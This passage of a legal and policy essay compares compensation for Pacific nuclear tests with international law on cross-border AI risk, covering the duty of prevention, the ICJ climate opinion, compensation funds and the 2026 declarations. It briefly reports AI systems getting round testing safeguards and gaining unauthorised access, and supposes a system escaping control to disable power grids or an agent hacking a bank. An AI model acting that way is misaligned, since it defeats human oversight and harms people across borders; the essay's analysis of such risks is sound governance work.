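### Why the outcomes differ

An obvious explanation for the difference between the French and British responses is that French Polynesians elect members of the French parliament, which funds their compensation, while I-Kiribati don't elect members of the British parliament. The other cases can be used to test this explanation.

| Claimants | Vote for the parliament that pays? | Main result |
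|---|---|---|
| French Polynesians | Yes | Little before 2018, then about 70,000 euros for each successful claim |
| Algerians near the French Saharan sites | No | Covered by the same law, but hardly any awards |
| British test veterans | Yes | Some pensions, no damages, a medal |
| People of Kiritimati | No | Removal of waste, no compensation |
| Australia | No | £20 million from Britain |
| Marshallese | No | A $150 million fund and other American spending |

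The comparison with Algeria supports the explanation. The Morin law has always covered people who were in the listed parts of the Sahara, and their claims go to the same committee. But they have no deputies, and they also lack paperwork in their own language and help with filing claims. The French history supports the explanation too. When CIVEN found a new way to refuse claims, Polynesian members could bring the matter back to parliament, and Reid Arbelot eventually used an inquiry to question the officials under oath. No member of the British parliament represents Kiritimati or could do the same for it.

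Polynesians had members of parliament throughout the tests, but those members did not get the tests halted, and a compensation law came only 14 years after the tests ended. Polynesian members have not always wanted wider compensation. Lana Tetuanui, a senator from French Polynesia, defended the amendment that put the 1 mSv threshold into law, and in 2026 she and Buffet proposed the six-month rule. Polynesia has only five votes in a parliament of more than 900 members, so passing the 2026 law took allies such as Le Gac, the chair of the inquiry. Le Gac represents Finistère, according to LCP. That department includes the naval port of Brest, and the Morin law covers French veterans as well as islanders.

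British veterans also had votes, while Australia had none in British elections. Australia's advantages were a government that could hold a public inquiry and negotiate as an equal, and measurable plutonium in the ground. Kiribati's government is small and poor, and the explosions over Kiritimati left much less contamination to measure.

The standard of proof seems to matter at least as much as political representation. British veterans won nothing in court, where they had to prove causation, but some won pensions, for which they needed only to raise a reasonable doubt. The success rate of French claims rose from 2.5 to 44 per cent when parliament changed the exception, although the deputies and the tests at issue were the same. Representation probably helped Polynesians most by letting them press repeatedly for a bad rule to be corrected. Britain has no compensation rule for I-Kiribati to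 correct, and they have no seat in its parliament from which to propose one.

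## Whether international law forbids imposing AI risk on other states

When Margolis and McDougal debated the hydrogen bomb tests in 1955, there was little settled law on dangers one country creates for people in another. There is now a general duty of prevention, which requires a state to take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. No international court has applied this duty to AI, and no treaty forbids governments from letting companies build AI systems that might endanger people abroad. A bystander state would have to show that the duty already covers AI.

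### A smelter and a minefield

The duty goes back largely to two disputes. The first concerned a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which sent sulphurous fumes over farms and forests in the American state of Washington in the 1920s and 1930s. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that Canada had to make the smelter stop causing damage, although a private company owned it. The rule applied only to serious injury that the other state could prove by clear and convincing evidence, a standard New Zealand could hardly have met against France.

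The other dispute began in 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The case is useful for AI because it did not involve pollution, but the comparison is limited because Albania knew of a specific hazard in a specific place.

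### The articles of 2001

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the duty in 19 articles on lawful activities that risk significant harm across borders. The Commission measures risk by combining the probability of an accident with its severity, so the articles also cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm.

That wording matters for AI. Suppose a well-informed observer put the chance that an AI system would kill everyone at only one in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be

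0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

The Commission does not ask for such a calculation, but the example shows why a low probability of harm does not by itself exempt an activity from the articles.

The legal standard is what a properly informed observer would have recognised, even if the people in charge underestimated the danger. The planners of Castle Bravo would have struggled to defend themselves under this standard, since scientists had already recognised the gap in their fallout data. A state owes due diligence, which is the care expected of "a good Government", and must take more care with more dangerous activities. It does not have to guarantee safety or answer for consequences that nobody could foresee.

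The articles then set out a procedure. The last column below applies it to AI.

| Stage | What the state of origin must do | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Require official permission, including for activities already under way | License the training or release of the most capable models |
| Assessment | Examine possible harm abroad before giving permission | Test for dangerous abilities and for ways a system could escape control |
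| Notification | Send the findings to states at risk and wait up to six months for a reply | Inform other governments before release |
| Consultation | Seek agreement in good faith on precautions | Negotiate safeguards and limits |
| Operation | Keep monitoring and sharing information | Report serious incidents |

States at risk cannot veto the activity, and if talks fail the other state may go ahead, though it must take their interests into account. A state that received no notice can demand it if it has reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk and documents them. During the talks that follow, it can ask for the activity to be temporarily suspended. Article 14 leaves a large gap for AI because it lets a government withhold information that is vital to national security or protected as an industrial secret. Much of what outsiders would want to know about an advanced model could fall under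 one of these exceptions. The government must still share what it can, such as a general description of the risk.

The General Assembly merely "took note" of the articles, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. The basic duty still binds states as customary law. The International Court has also confirmed that states must assess serious environmental risks to their neighbours. It is much less clear that custom includes details such as the six-month wait.

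### The principles of 2006

A state that takes every reasonable precaution and still has an accident has broken no rule, and the victims may have no claim against it. For such cases, the Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss recommend that states ensure prompt and adequate compensation, make the operator liable without proof of fault, and require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should make sure more is available.

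The 1986 Marshall Islands settlement had no such guarantee, so most of the Tribunal's awards went unpaid. But the principles are only recommendations. The International Law Commission described the regime as "general and residual", meant for activities that have no special rules. AI would fit that description, but governments would have to choose to apply the principles to it.

### What the climate opinion added

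Lawyers long disagreed about whether a state could complain before any harm occurred. In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), who led the final years of the drafting, recalls that the first scheme, from the early 1980s, gave other states no right of action over a failure to take precautions. A later proposal gave them one only if harm followed. The International Court of Justice seemed to take a similar view in river disputes it decided in 2010 and 2015.

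In its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court said that a failure to take appropriate action could be unlawful "whether that act causes harm or not". The law professor Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), considers this a crucial clarification. A state must still prove harm to get compensation, but to have the conduct stopped it need only show that the precautions do not match the risk. Australia and New Zealand would have had an easier case in 1973 under this rule, but would still have had to show that French fallout posed a significant risk.

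The judges also said that due diligence "should be determined objectively", so a government cannot decide for itself what is reasonable. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) lists the factors, which include scientific knowledge, international standards, the urgency of the risk and the state's own capabilities. A rich country with strong institutions has to do more than a poor one. A state remains responsible when others contribute to the danger, and it is also responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

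Finally, the Court held that states owe these climate duties to the whole international community, so any state may invoke them. The Court had left that question open when Australia raised it over nuclear tests.

All of this concerned the environment, where the judges could measure conduct against sources such as the Paris Agreement's temperature goal and the reports of the UN's climate panel, which governments accept as authoritative. AI has no agreed limit comparable to the temperature goal. However, the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to UN News (2025), and the panel's findings could eventually help a court decide what a well-informed government should have known.

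### How Vanuatu got the question to the Court

Vanuatu has about 300,000 people and contributes almost nothing to climate change. In 2019, students at the University of the South Pacific's law school in Vanuatu began a campaign for an advisory opinion. The government adopted the idea in 2021 and assembled a group of 18 countries to draft the question. According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, more than 130 states supported the request by the time the General Assembly considered it in March 2023. UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court’s opinion* reports that the Assembly adopted it by consensus.

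Palau tried something similar in 2011 but did not get enough support. Vanuatu won more support partly because it spent years on diplomacy and asked about the obligations of all states, so no government had to vote for a question aimed at a particular ally.

An advisory opinion suits bystander states because it has no defendant and so requires no state's consent. The need for consent stopped most of the Marshall Islands' 2014 cases. The General Assembly can ask for an opinion on any legal question by majority vote, and no country has a veto. A specialised UN agency can ask only about its own work, which is why the Court refused in 1996 to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons, though it answered a similar one from the General Assembly.

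An advisory opinion does not bind anyone, award money or order a government to stop, but it can change which actions are convenient for a government. In 2019 the Court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain rejected the advice and missed the General Assembly's deadline, but in 2025 it signed a treaty recognising Mauritius's sovereignty over the islands. In the climate opinion, the judges described the role of law in solving climate change as "important but ultimately limited".

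### The argument from precaution and the right to life

The most ambitious legal argument about AI comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious or irreversible harm. This principle is part of general international law.
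3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including uncertain ones.
4. That obligation covers private developers and people in other countries.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Expert concern is enough to support the first premise, which requires only a real possibility. The numerical estimates are less reliable. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They write that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but they also cite a second survey from that year with a median answer of 5 per cent.

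The second premise is about half right, because the legal support for precaution concerns environmental harm. Precaution appears in treaties on the climate, biodiversity and chemicals. In 2011 the law of the sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards making it customary law, and the climate opinion, which came out after the article's preprint, treats it as part of due diligence. Druzin and colleagues cite several authorities that weaken the premise in their footnotes. World Trade Organization judges said in 1998 that the principle still lacked authoritative formulation outside environmental law, and a trade panel found in 2006 that its general status remained unsettled.

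Even where the principle applies, it may permit regulation without requiring it. Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove their systems safe. They cite Judge Weeramantry's 1995 argument that the party creating a danger usually holds the information about it. This is sensible policy, especially for AI companies, but Weeramantry was dissenting, and in 2010 the Court declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills.

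Critics of precaution object that it counts speculative harms and ignores the benefits of innovation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made an influential version of this argument, but he accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That exception fits the risk of extinction from AI much better than it fits harms like biased hiring software.

To support the third premise, Druzin and colleagues rely on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee says states must address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the islanders who brought that case won on their rights to home life and culture and lost on the right to life. The European cases in the article also offer less support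 than they appear to, because in several of them people had already died from a known local danger, such as a rubbish tip that exploded.

The premise about people abroad is probably the weakest. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage outside its territory if the cause lies under its control. That would protect a person in Kiribati from an American laboratory, but the United States has not joined the treaty the court applies. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that the human rights duties of 32 other countries did not extend to six young people in Portugal who had sued them over climate change.

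Companies are less of a problem. Human rights law does not bind them directly, but it does require governments to control them.

Even if all the premises held, states would only have to set up some effective system of rules, licensing and supervision, and they would have considerable freedom in designing it. A government could meet this duty and still race to develop AI. Druzin and colleagues leave the system's form to later work.

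### Applying the duty of prevention to software

The duty of prevention looks like a better foundation. It protects people abroad by definition, and it already covers unlikely disasters. The main difficulty is that the 2001 articles apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude damage from monetary and social policies, so it required a physical link that does not depend on somebody's later decision. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons store will explode by accident, but not the possibility that its owner will start a war.

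By that test, the articles clearly don't cover AI that puts foreign workers out of a job. If a system escaped its operators and shut down another country's power grid, a court could compare the case to the exploding store, though the comparison is imperfect because software is not an explosive. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus, the terrorist's decision would come between the activity and the harm, so the claim would be harder to make.

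The customary duty may be wider than this limit, which the Commission chose to keep its project manageable. The principle in the Corfu Channel case refers to other states' rights in general. Digital attacks also do material damage. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, mentions NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017 that spread worldwide and disrupted shipping and the production of medicines. But in 2015 a group of government experts at the UN listed a duty not to let territory be used for harmful cyber operations as a voluntary norm. So the objection remains serious, at least until a court or a treaty settles it.

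The objection that private companies, not governments, build the systems is much easier to answer, because the Trail smelter was also private. It is harder to say which government is responsible when a company from one country trains a model in another. The articles assign responsibility first by territory, so a country that hosts a data centre could owe duties over a model its government barely understands. Developing countries raised this problem during the drafting, after gas from an American-controlled chemical plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India.

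Governments may also argue that the probabilities are too disputed to create any duty. A complaining state does need more than a vague fear, but the climate opinion requires states to respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". Heads of companies building AI have publicly warned about it, so a government that hosts those companies would find it hard to argue that no informed observer could see a risk. The dispute over probabilities has more bearing on how much the government must do. It gives the government little reason to skip an assessment, though it is a stronger reason for refusing to halt development altogether.

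### Compensation across borders

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on AI governance has neglected how to help people who are harmed when prevention fails. National courts may be unable to decide who is responsible when, for example, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Tran sorts harms by how complex they are and how long they take to unfold. Insurance works best when the victims and losses are easy to identify, and insurers already offer some cover for chatbot errors. A sudden attack on infrastructure in several countries would require governments to respond quickly and jointly. Slow, diffuse damage, such as the corruption of public information, is the hardest to compensate because it is hard to establish who lost what.

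Tran looks for models in vaccine injury schemes, nuclear liability treaties, financial rescues and environmental law. Useful features include liability without fault, liability channelled to one party so that victims need not work out who in a supply chain was responsible, and funds that pool the risk. The Pacific record suggests adding a presumption of causation and an agreement on who refills the fund if it runs out.

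Tran does not propose a particular institution, partly because states competing over AI have little reason to agree on one. Compensation may work for a failed hospital system or a crashed market, but the disaster that worries Druzin and colleagues would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

### Consent and the choice of court

Sayapin, a law professor in Kazakhstan writing in April 2026, thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that the legal order relies on states' consent and reacts to breaches by identifiable actors. AI harm can arise from the interaction of many systems that no single actor controls, and it may be irreversible before anyone assigns blame. He wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to look for risks, with compulsory assessments and shared oversight. He also argues that some technologies need collective limits that do not depend on each state's agreement.

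The diagnosis is good, but the last proposal lacks a mechanism for binding unwilling states. The UN Security Council can bind states against their will, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Customary law binds even states that have signed no treaty, which is why the duty of prevention applies to both countries. But a state that persistently objects while a new customary rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. If other governments began to treat limits on AI as customary law, either country could object from the start, as France did over atmospheric tests.

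Finding a court to hear a claim is just as hard. The United States and China do not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the court lacks that jurisdiction over them even in cases about rules in which every state has an interest. Britain, where Google has its main AI laboratory, accepts it but excludes suits by Commonwealth members, which include most of the independent Pacific states.

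Druzin and colleagues answer that human rights bodies already have jurisdiction. That is true for many countries, but it doesn't help much against the two that matter most, China and the United States. China has never ratified the treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it, but does not allow individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee. It has declared that it accepts complaints from other states that have made the same declaration, including Australia and New Zealand. No state has ever used this procedure, which leads only to conciliation.

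That leaves an advisory opinion, which no government appears to have formally proposed on AI. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) reports an open letter in which campaigners instead seek a special session on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Elders, a group of former leaders, want a country to ask the International Law Commission, through the Assembly, to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. A treaty could do more than an opinion, but only for the states that joined it.

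A group of bystander states could ask what international law requires of governments whose companies develop AI that may cause catastrophic harm abroad. To get a useful answer, they should probably ask separately about assessment, notice, regulation of companies and the consequences of a breach. They should also ask whether the duty of prevention covers harm that software causes, since much of the rest depends on the answer.

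Such a request would carry two risks. The climate opinion took 28 months from request to delivery, which is a long time in AI development. And the judges might give an answer that the leading AI states could use to defend their conduct. In 1996 the Court said that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split 7 to 7 on that passage, and the President's casting vote carried it.

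## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The physicist Michael Nielsen began a January 2026 talk on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with Castle Bravo. In the published text, *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), he describes Bravo as a case of outstanding scientists missing a deadly possibility "latent in nature" because they thought lithium-7 would stay inert. He compares it with leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He fears that a superintelligence would discover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while societies could still defend themselves only as fast as their institutions allow.

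Nielsen's account of what went wrong at Bravo leaves out the fact that the programme's scientists had recognised a gap in their fallout data before the test. Including it makes Bravo a better precedent for bystander states, because going ahead despite a known gap in the evidence is harder to excuse than being surprised.

Nielsen also recalls that physicists in the 1940s investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. The bomb's designers could work from known physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will behave before they train it, so their estimate would be mostly judgement. Publishing it would still give outsiders an estimate to dispute, which the people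 of Rongelap never had.

Pacific governments do not seem to have compared AI with the tests, though they have raised both subjects at the UN. Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, asked the Security Council for a global framework on AI in peace and security, according to FBC News' *PM urges global action before AI risks spiral* (2025). In September 2026 President Heine of the Marshall Islands asked the General Assembly for an apology for the tests. PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026) reports that in the same speech she argued against seabed mining, opposing "guesswork" about the oceans and saying, "There are no do overs." The same objection could apply to AI.

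Critics of nuclear analogies mostly object to treating AI like a weapon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that efforts to stop its spread, like those governments make with nuclear weapons, would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. This is a good objection to copying arms control, but it applies less to a comparison with the tests, which harmed outsiders even though no one was using the bombs as weapons.

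### Nine features compared

Nielsen's comparison is mainly about expert error. The rest of this table, including every judgement in the last column, is inferred from the Pacific record.

| Feature | Pacific tests | AI in 2026 | Effect of the difference on a bystander's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Islanders had little or no say | Most governments have little or no say | Weaker in law, because no trusteeship agreement applies |
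| Expert error | Officials played down gaps in their knowledge | Many developers warn of the danger | Stronger |
| Risk data | Testing states held and classified it | Companies hold most of it, but outsiders can test released models | Somewhat stronger |
| Security rationale | The tests were for weapons | Much of the work is commercial | Stronger |
| Benefits | Few for exposed people, apart from jobs and spending | Wide but uneven | Weaker |
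| Who acts | Governments | Mostly companies | Mixed |
| Exposure | Heaviest on a few atolls | Possibly worldwide, including the builders | More allies, but a weaker complaint about unequal burdens |
| Cause | Scientists could trace fallout to an explosion | Often hard to trace to one system | Weaker for compensation |
| Ability to pay | The testing states survived and were rich | In the worst case, nobody is left | Weaker for compensation, stronger for prevention |

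### Consent, warnings and data

The United States had agreed in writing to protect the health of the Marshallese, which gave them a legal advantage that bystander states lack today. Neither the United States nor China has made Kiribati such a promise about AI, so Kiribati would have to rely on the general duty of prevention.

Bystander states do have their own governments and seats at the UN. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in November that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. But participating countries cannot refuse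 anything at the Dialogue, so taking part does not amount to consent.

Buying a chatbot does not mean agreeing to let its maker train a successor it cannot control. But a state racing to build AI might argue that countries which buy AI have accepted its risks, much as China's delegate argued in 1954 that the Marshallese had tacitly accepted that the tests were legal. A government that signs a large AI contract would be wise to state in writing that it has not accepted those risks.

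AI developers have been more open about the danger than American officials were in 1954. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the President of the Republic of Finland, cites warnings from leading scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. It adds that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Developers who have issued such warnings can hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But if courts treat honest warnings as evidence of fault, company lawyers may advise executives to stop giving them.

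Outsiders can also examine a released AI model, much as Japanese chemists analysed the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. They cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally unless the company lets them. The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report in Geneva in July, according to UNDP's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* (2026). A similar UN committee on radiation, created in 1955, relied on data from governments, including those testing nuclear weapons. The AI panel could likewise have to rely on data from the companies that build the models.

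### A danger the builders share

In 1954 American officials would not risk an accidental explosion near Honolulu, so they chose a method that endangered the atolls. AI companies cannot move the worst risk away from home. An AI system that escaped control could harm people in San Francisco or Beijing as easily as people in Majuro.

This gives the builders a selfish reason to be careful, and it gives bystander states allies among the citizens of the racing states. It also weakens the complaint that outsiders carry a burden insiders have avoided. The remaining complaint is that a few companies and governments are risking everyone's safety and will keep most of the gains.

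Lesser harms may still fall unequally. According to allAfrica, a brief from the UN panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Companies do most AI development, which helps bystanders in some ways. A company has customers and assets abroad, and it lacks the immunity that usually protects a government from being sued in another country's courts. But the duty of prevention binds states, so a bystander must also show that a government failed to regulate the company properly.

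National security is a weaker excuse for secrecy about a commercial product than about a bomb. That could change as armies use the same models. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If a government declares a model a military asset, it can keep test results secret for the same reasons that the states testing nuclear weapons gave.

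Proving what caused a harm is likely to be harder with AI than it was with fallout. A cyberattack might involve one company's model, another company's changes to it and a criminal's instructions, and the companies would hold many of the relevant records. A presumption of causation could help, but someone would have to decide which harms and which systems it covers. A state that only wants precautions in advance doesn't have to prove what caused a particular harm.

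### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can argue that stopping would not protect anyone. If the United States stopped, China would probably continue, and the rest of the world would face the same danger from a developer that might be less careful. Chinese officials can say the same about the United States. A country with a clear lead could also use some of that lead to work on safety, while a country that is behind has little influence over how others build AI.

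A second argument against the comparison is that AI can help people far from the laboratories with medicine, education and science, while the Bravo test offered the people of Rongelap no such benefits. Delaying AI therefore harms people too. If a better model would produce a treatment one year earlier, stopping work on it means some patients die.

Governments outside the AI race are asking for more AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November summit in Barbados wanted regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have some computing power. At the same summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI needed to spread faster in the global South.

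These arguments are serious, but having a rival is a better reason to move fast than to skip precautions. In 1952, despite its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the United States took the precaution of putting the people of Ujelang on a ship before a test. An AI developer that fears a rival can still report accidents, prepare to shut a system down and let outsiders test its models.

The argument about rivals also leaves out the chance that the rival fails or slows down. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if one country races, *q* the chance that its rival builds the system anyway if that country stops, and *s* the chance of catastrophe if the rival does so. Counting only this risk, stopping is safer for bystanders when

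*q* × *s* < *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 5 per cent and *s* is 8 per cent, so the rival is more dangerous. Stopping then lowers the risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, but raises it to 6.4 per cent if *q* is 80 per cent. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on *q*, and the governments that want to race are usually the ones estimating it.

Both governments could also slow down together. In September Guterres said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The 1963 treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to stop a dangerous activity, but other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away, and the rivals could keep testing underground. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell what a data centre is doing, and there may be no safer way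 to develop AI that is equally useful.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Companies near the front may want a slowdown partly to protect their lead. But if the executives are sincere, outside governments could help by offering rules that apply to every company.

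The benefits of AI justify less risk than they first seem to, because people can keep using today's models while developers take longer over the next one. The relevant benefit is therefore only what the next model would add. French Polynesia's experience is also a reason not to treat benefits as compensation for risk. The test centre brought jobs and a lot of French money, and after 1996 France paid the territory about 150 million euros a year to make up for the centre's closure, but none of this gave a cancer patient there an individual right to compensation.

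### What a compensation fund could and could not pay for

Suppose that in 2027 the states racing to build AI and their companies set up a fund for people abroad whom AI harms. The figures in this example are invented, but the gap between the fund and the later assessment of damages is about the same as in the Marshall Islands.

- The companies and governments pay in $10 billion as a final settlement of all future claims.
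- The fund earns 5 per cent a year and pays nothing out for five years.
- In 2032 an AI system disables banks, hospitals and power grids in several countries, and 20,000 people die.
- A tribunal values the damage at $160 billion, 16 times the original fund. Of this, $100 billion is for property and lost income and $60 billion is for the deaths, at $3 million each.

By then the fund holds

$10 billion × 1.05⁵ ≈ $12.8 billion

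If the tribunal treats all claims equally, each claimant receives 8 per cent of their award. A family that should get $3 million for a death gets about $240,000.

A duty to refill the fund would help. If the contributors paid another $10 billion every year and the unpaid awards earned 5 per cent interest, they would clear the debt in about 27 years. Many claimants would die before then. More than 40 per cent of people with Marshallese injury awards died before receiving the full amount. A larger fund, compulsory insurance or a government guarantee would get money to people sooner.

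With enough money, the tribunal could compensate for most of the $100 billion in lost property and income. It could also support the families of the dead, but the $60 billion would not undo any of the 20,000 deaths. Even if Congress had paid their award in full, the people of Enewetak could not have gotten back the 33 years they spent on Ujelang.

Compensation can also prevent harm by giving companies a reason to be careful, but this works badly for the largest disasters. Take the one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction used earlier, which means 800,000 expected deaths. At $3 million each, the expected loss is $2.4 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than it has, so even if somebody survived to sue, its expected payment would be at most

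0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

A company that cared only about its legal bill would therefore spend at most $100 million to remove a danger 24,000 times as costly. It would owe no damages if everyone died.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial answer in 2024. Courts would order extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the larger risk while courts could still make them, which might not be possible after a catastrophe. The proposal depends on near misses happening and on outsiders hearing about them, so it would not help if a system's first failure were a severe one. Guterres has called for more openness about near misses, though mainly so that countries can learn from one another.

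Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Nuclear energy only partly supports his point. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear power station liable without proof of fault, but they often cap the amount, and the Soviet Union paid other countries nothing after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. A state that might suffer irreversible harm from AI should bargain first for testing, limits and a way to shut systems down, and rely on the fund only if those fail.

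### What non-racing states can use

Some states outside the race make things the racers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies provide essential chemicals and equipment, and South Korean companies make much of the memory AI chips use. In theory, their governments could make exports conditional on safety rules.

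So far the Netherlands and Japan have mostly used their control over chipmaking equipment to help the United States against China. In 2023, after American pressure, both restricted exports of this equipment to China. Using that control against the United States would be far harder, because the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts and both countries rely on American military protection. New Zealand was in a similar position in 1986, when France threatened its butter exports.

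Setting conditions on market access may be more practical. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The fine for breaking these rules can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. American and Chinese companies must also obey the Act if they want European customers. But it does little about a model that a company never puts on the European market.

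Most small states cannot do this alone. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so losing it as a customer would barely affect an AI company. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, still wants a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, which she said "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. She also thinks a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacks a Barbadian bank.

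Both ideas are sensible, and Caribbean or Pacific governments would be more likely to get them into a contract if they bought AI together. The switch would protect a country from a service it had bought, but not from a system that attacked from somewhere else, which is closer to what happened at Rongelap.

Pacific island leaders endorsed their first joint position on AI at their 2026 meeting in Palau and agreed to consider a regional governance framework in 2027, as Ligaiula reports for PINA. A common set of contract terms would also be useful. The Marshall Islands has further leverage from the missile range at Kwajalein, which helped it obtain trust fund money in 2023, but it would have to decide whether to use that leverage on AI or on its unpaid nuclear claims.

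Together, small states have many votes in the UN General Assembly. The 12 Pacific island members have 12 of the 193 votes, while the United States and China have one each and no veto. At this year's Assembly, 135 leaders, representing well over half the membership, raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A leader who mentions AI in a speech may not vote against the United States or China, but a request for an advisory opinion would need only a simple majority.

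### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September, Norway and Finland led the call for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. It asks for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and help verify them. The signatories include Australia and Kazakhstan, both former sites of nuclear tests. No Pacific island state signed, nor did the United States or China.

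The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

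Stanciuc notes that the American treasury secretary joined the discussions but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

Three of the declaration's promises matter most to bystander states:

- Developers will build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training. This is useful, but a system that has escaped is no longer within their control.
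- Signatories will share information about serious incidents and publish the findings of their evaluations, except for sensitive ones. The text does not say who decides what is sensitive.
- Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

The promise about responsibility comes closer to the Pacific claims than anything else in these texts. It protects "the interests of those affected", but it is also meant to give AI companies "legal certainty". The 1986 settlement with the Marshall Islands gave the United States legal certainty, but the fund it provided for claimants ran out. Bystander states should therefore want any liability rules to guarantee payment.

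The Paris Call has no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks effective enforcement. Macron has suggested enforcing it by making agreement to its principles a condition of market access. If the European Union did that, companies would have a strong reason to sign, regardless of their own governments' views.

On 23 November, at the end of the summit in Barbados, Guterres appealed to UN members to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. The framework would include common tests, safety measures, transparency rules, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford to do this themselves. The next day he told the Security Council that effective cooperation also means agreeing on "common baselines" for frontier systems.

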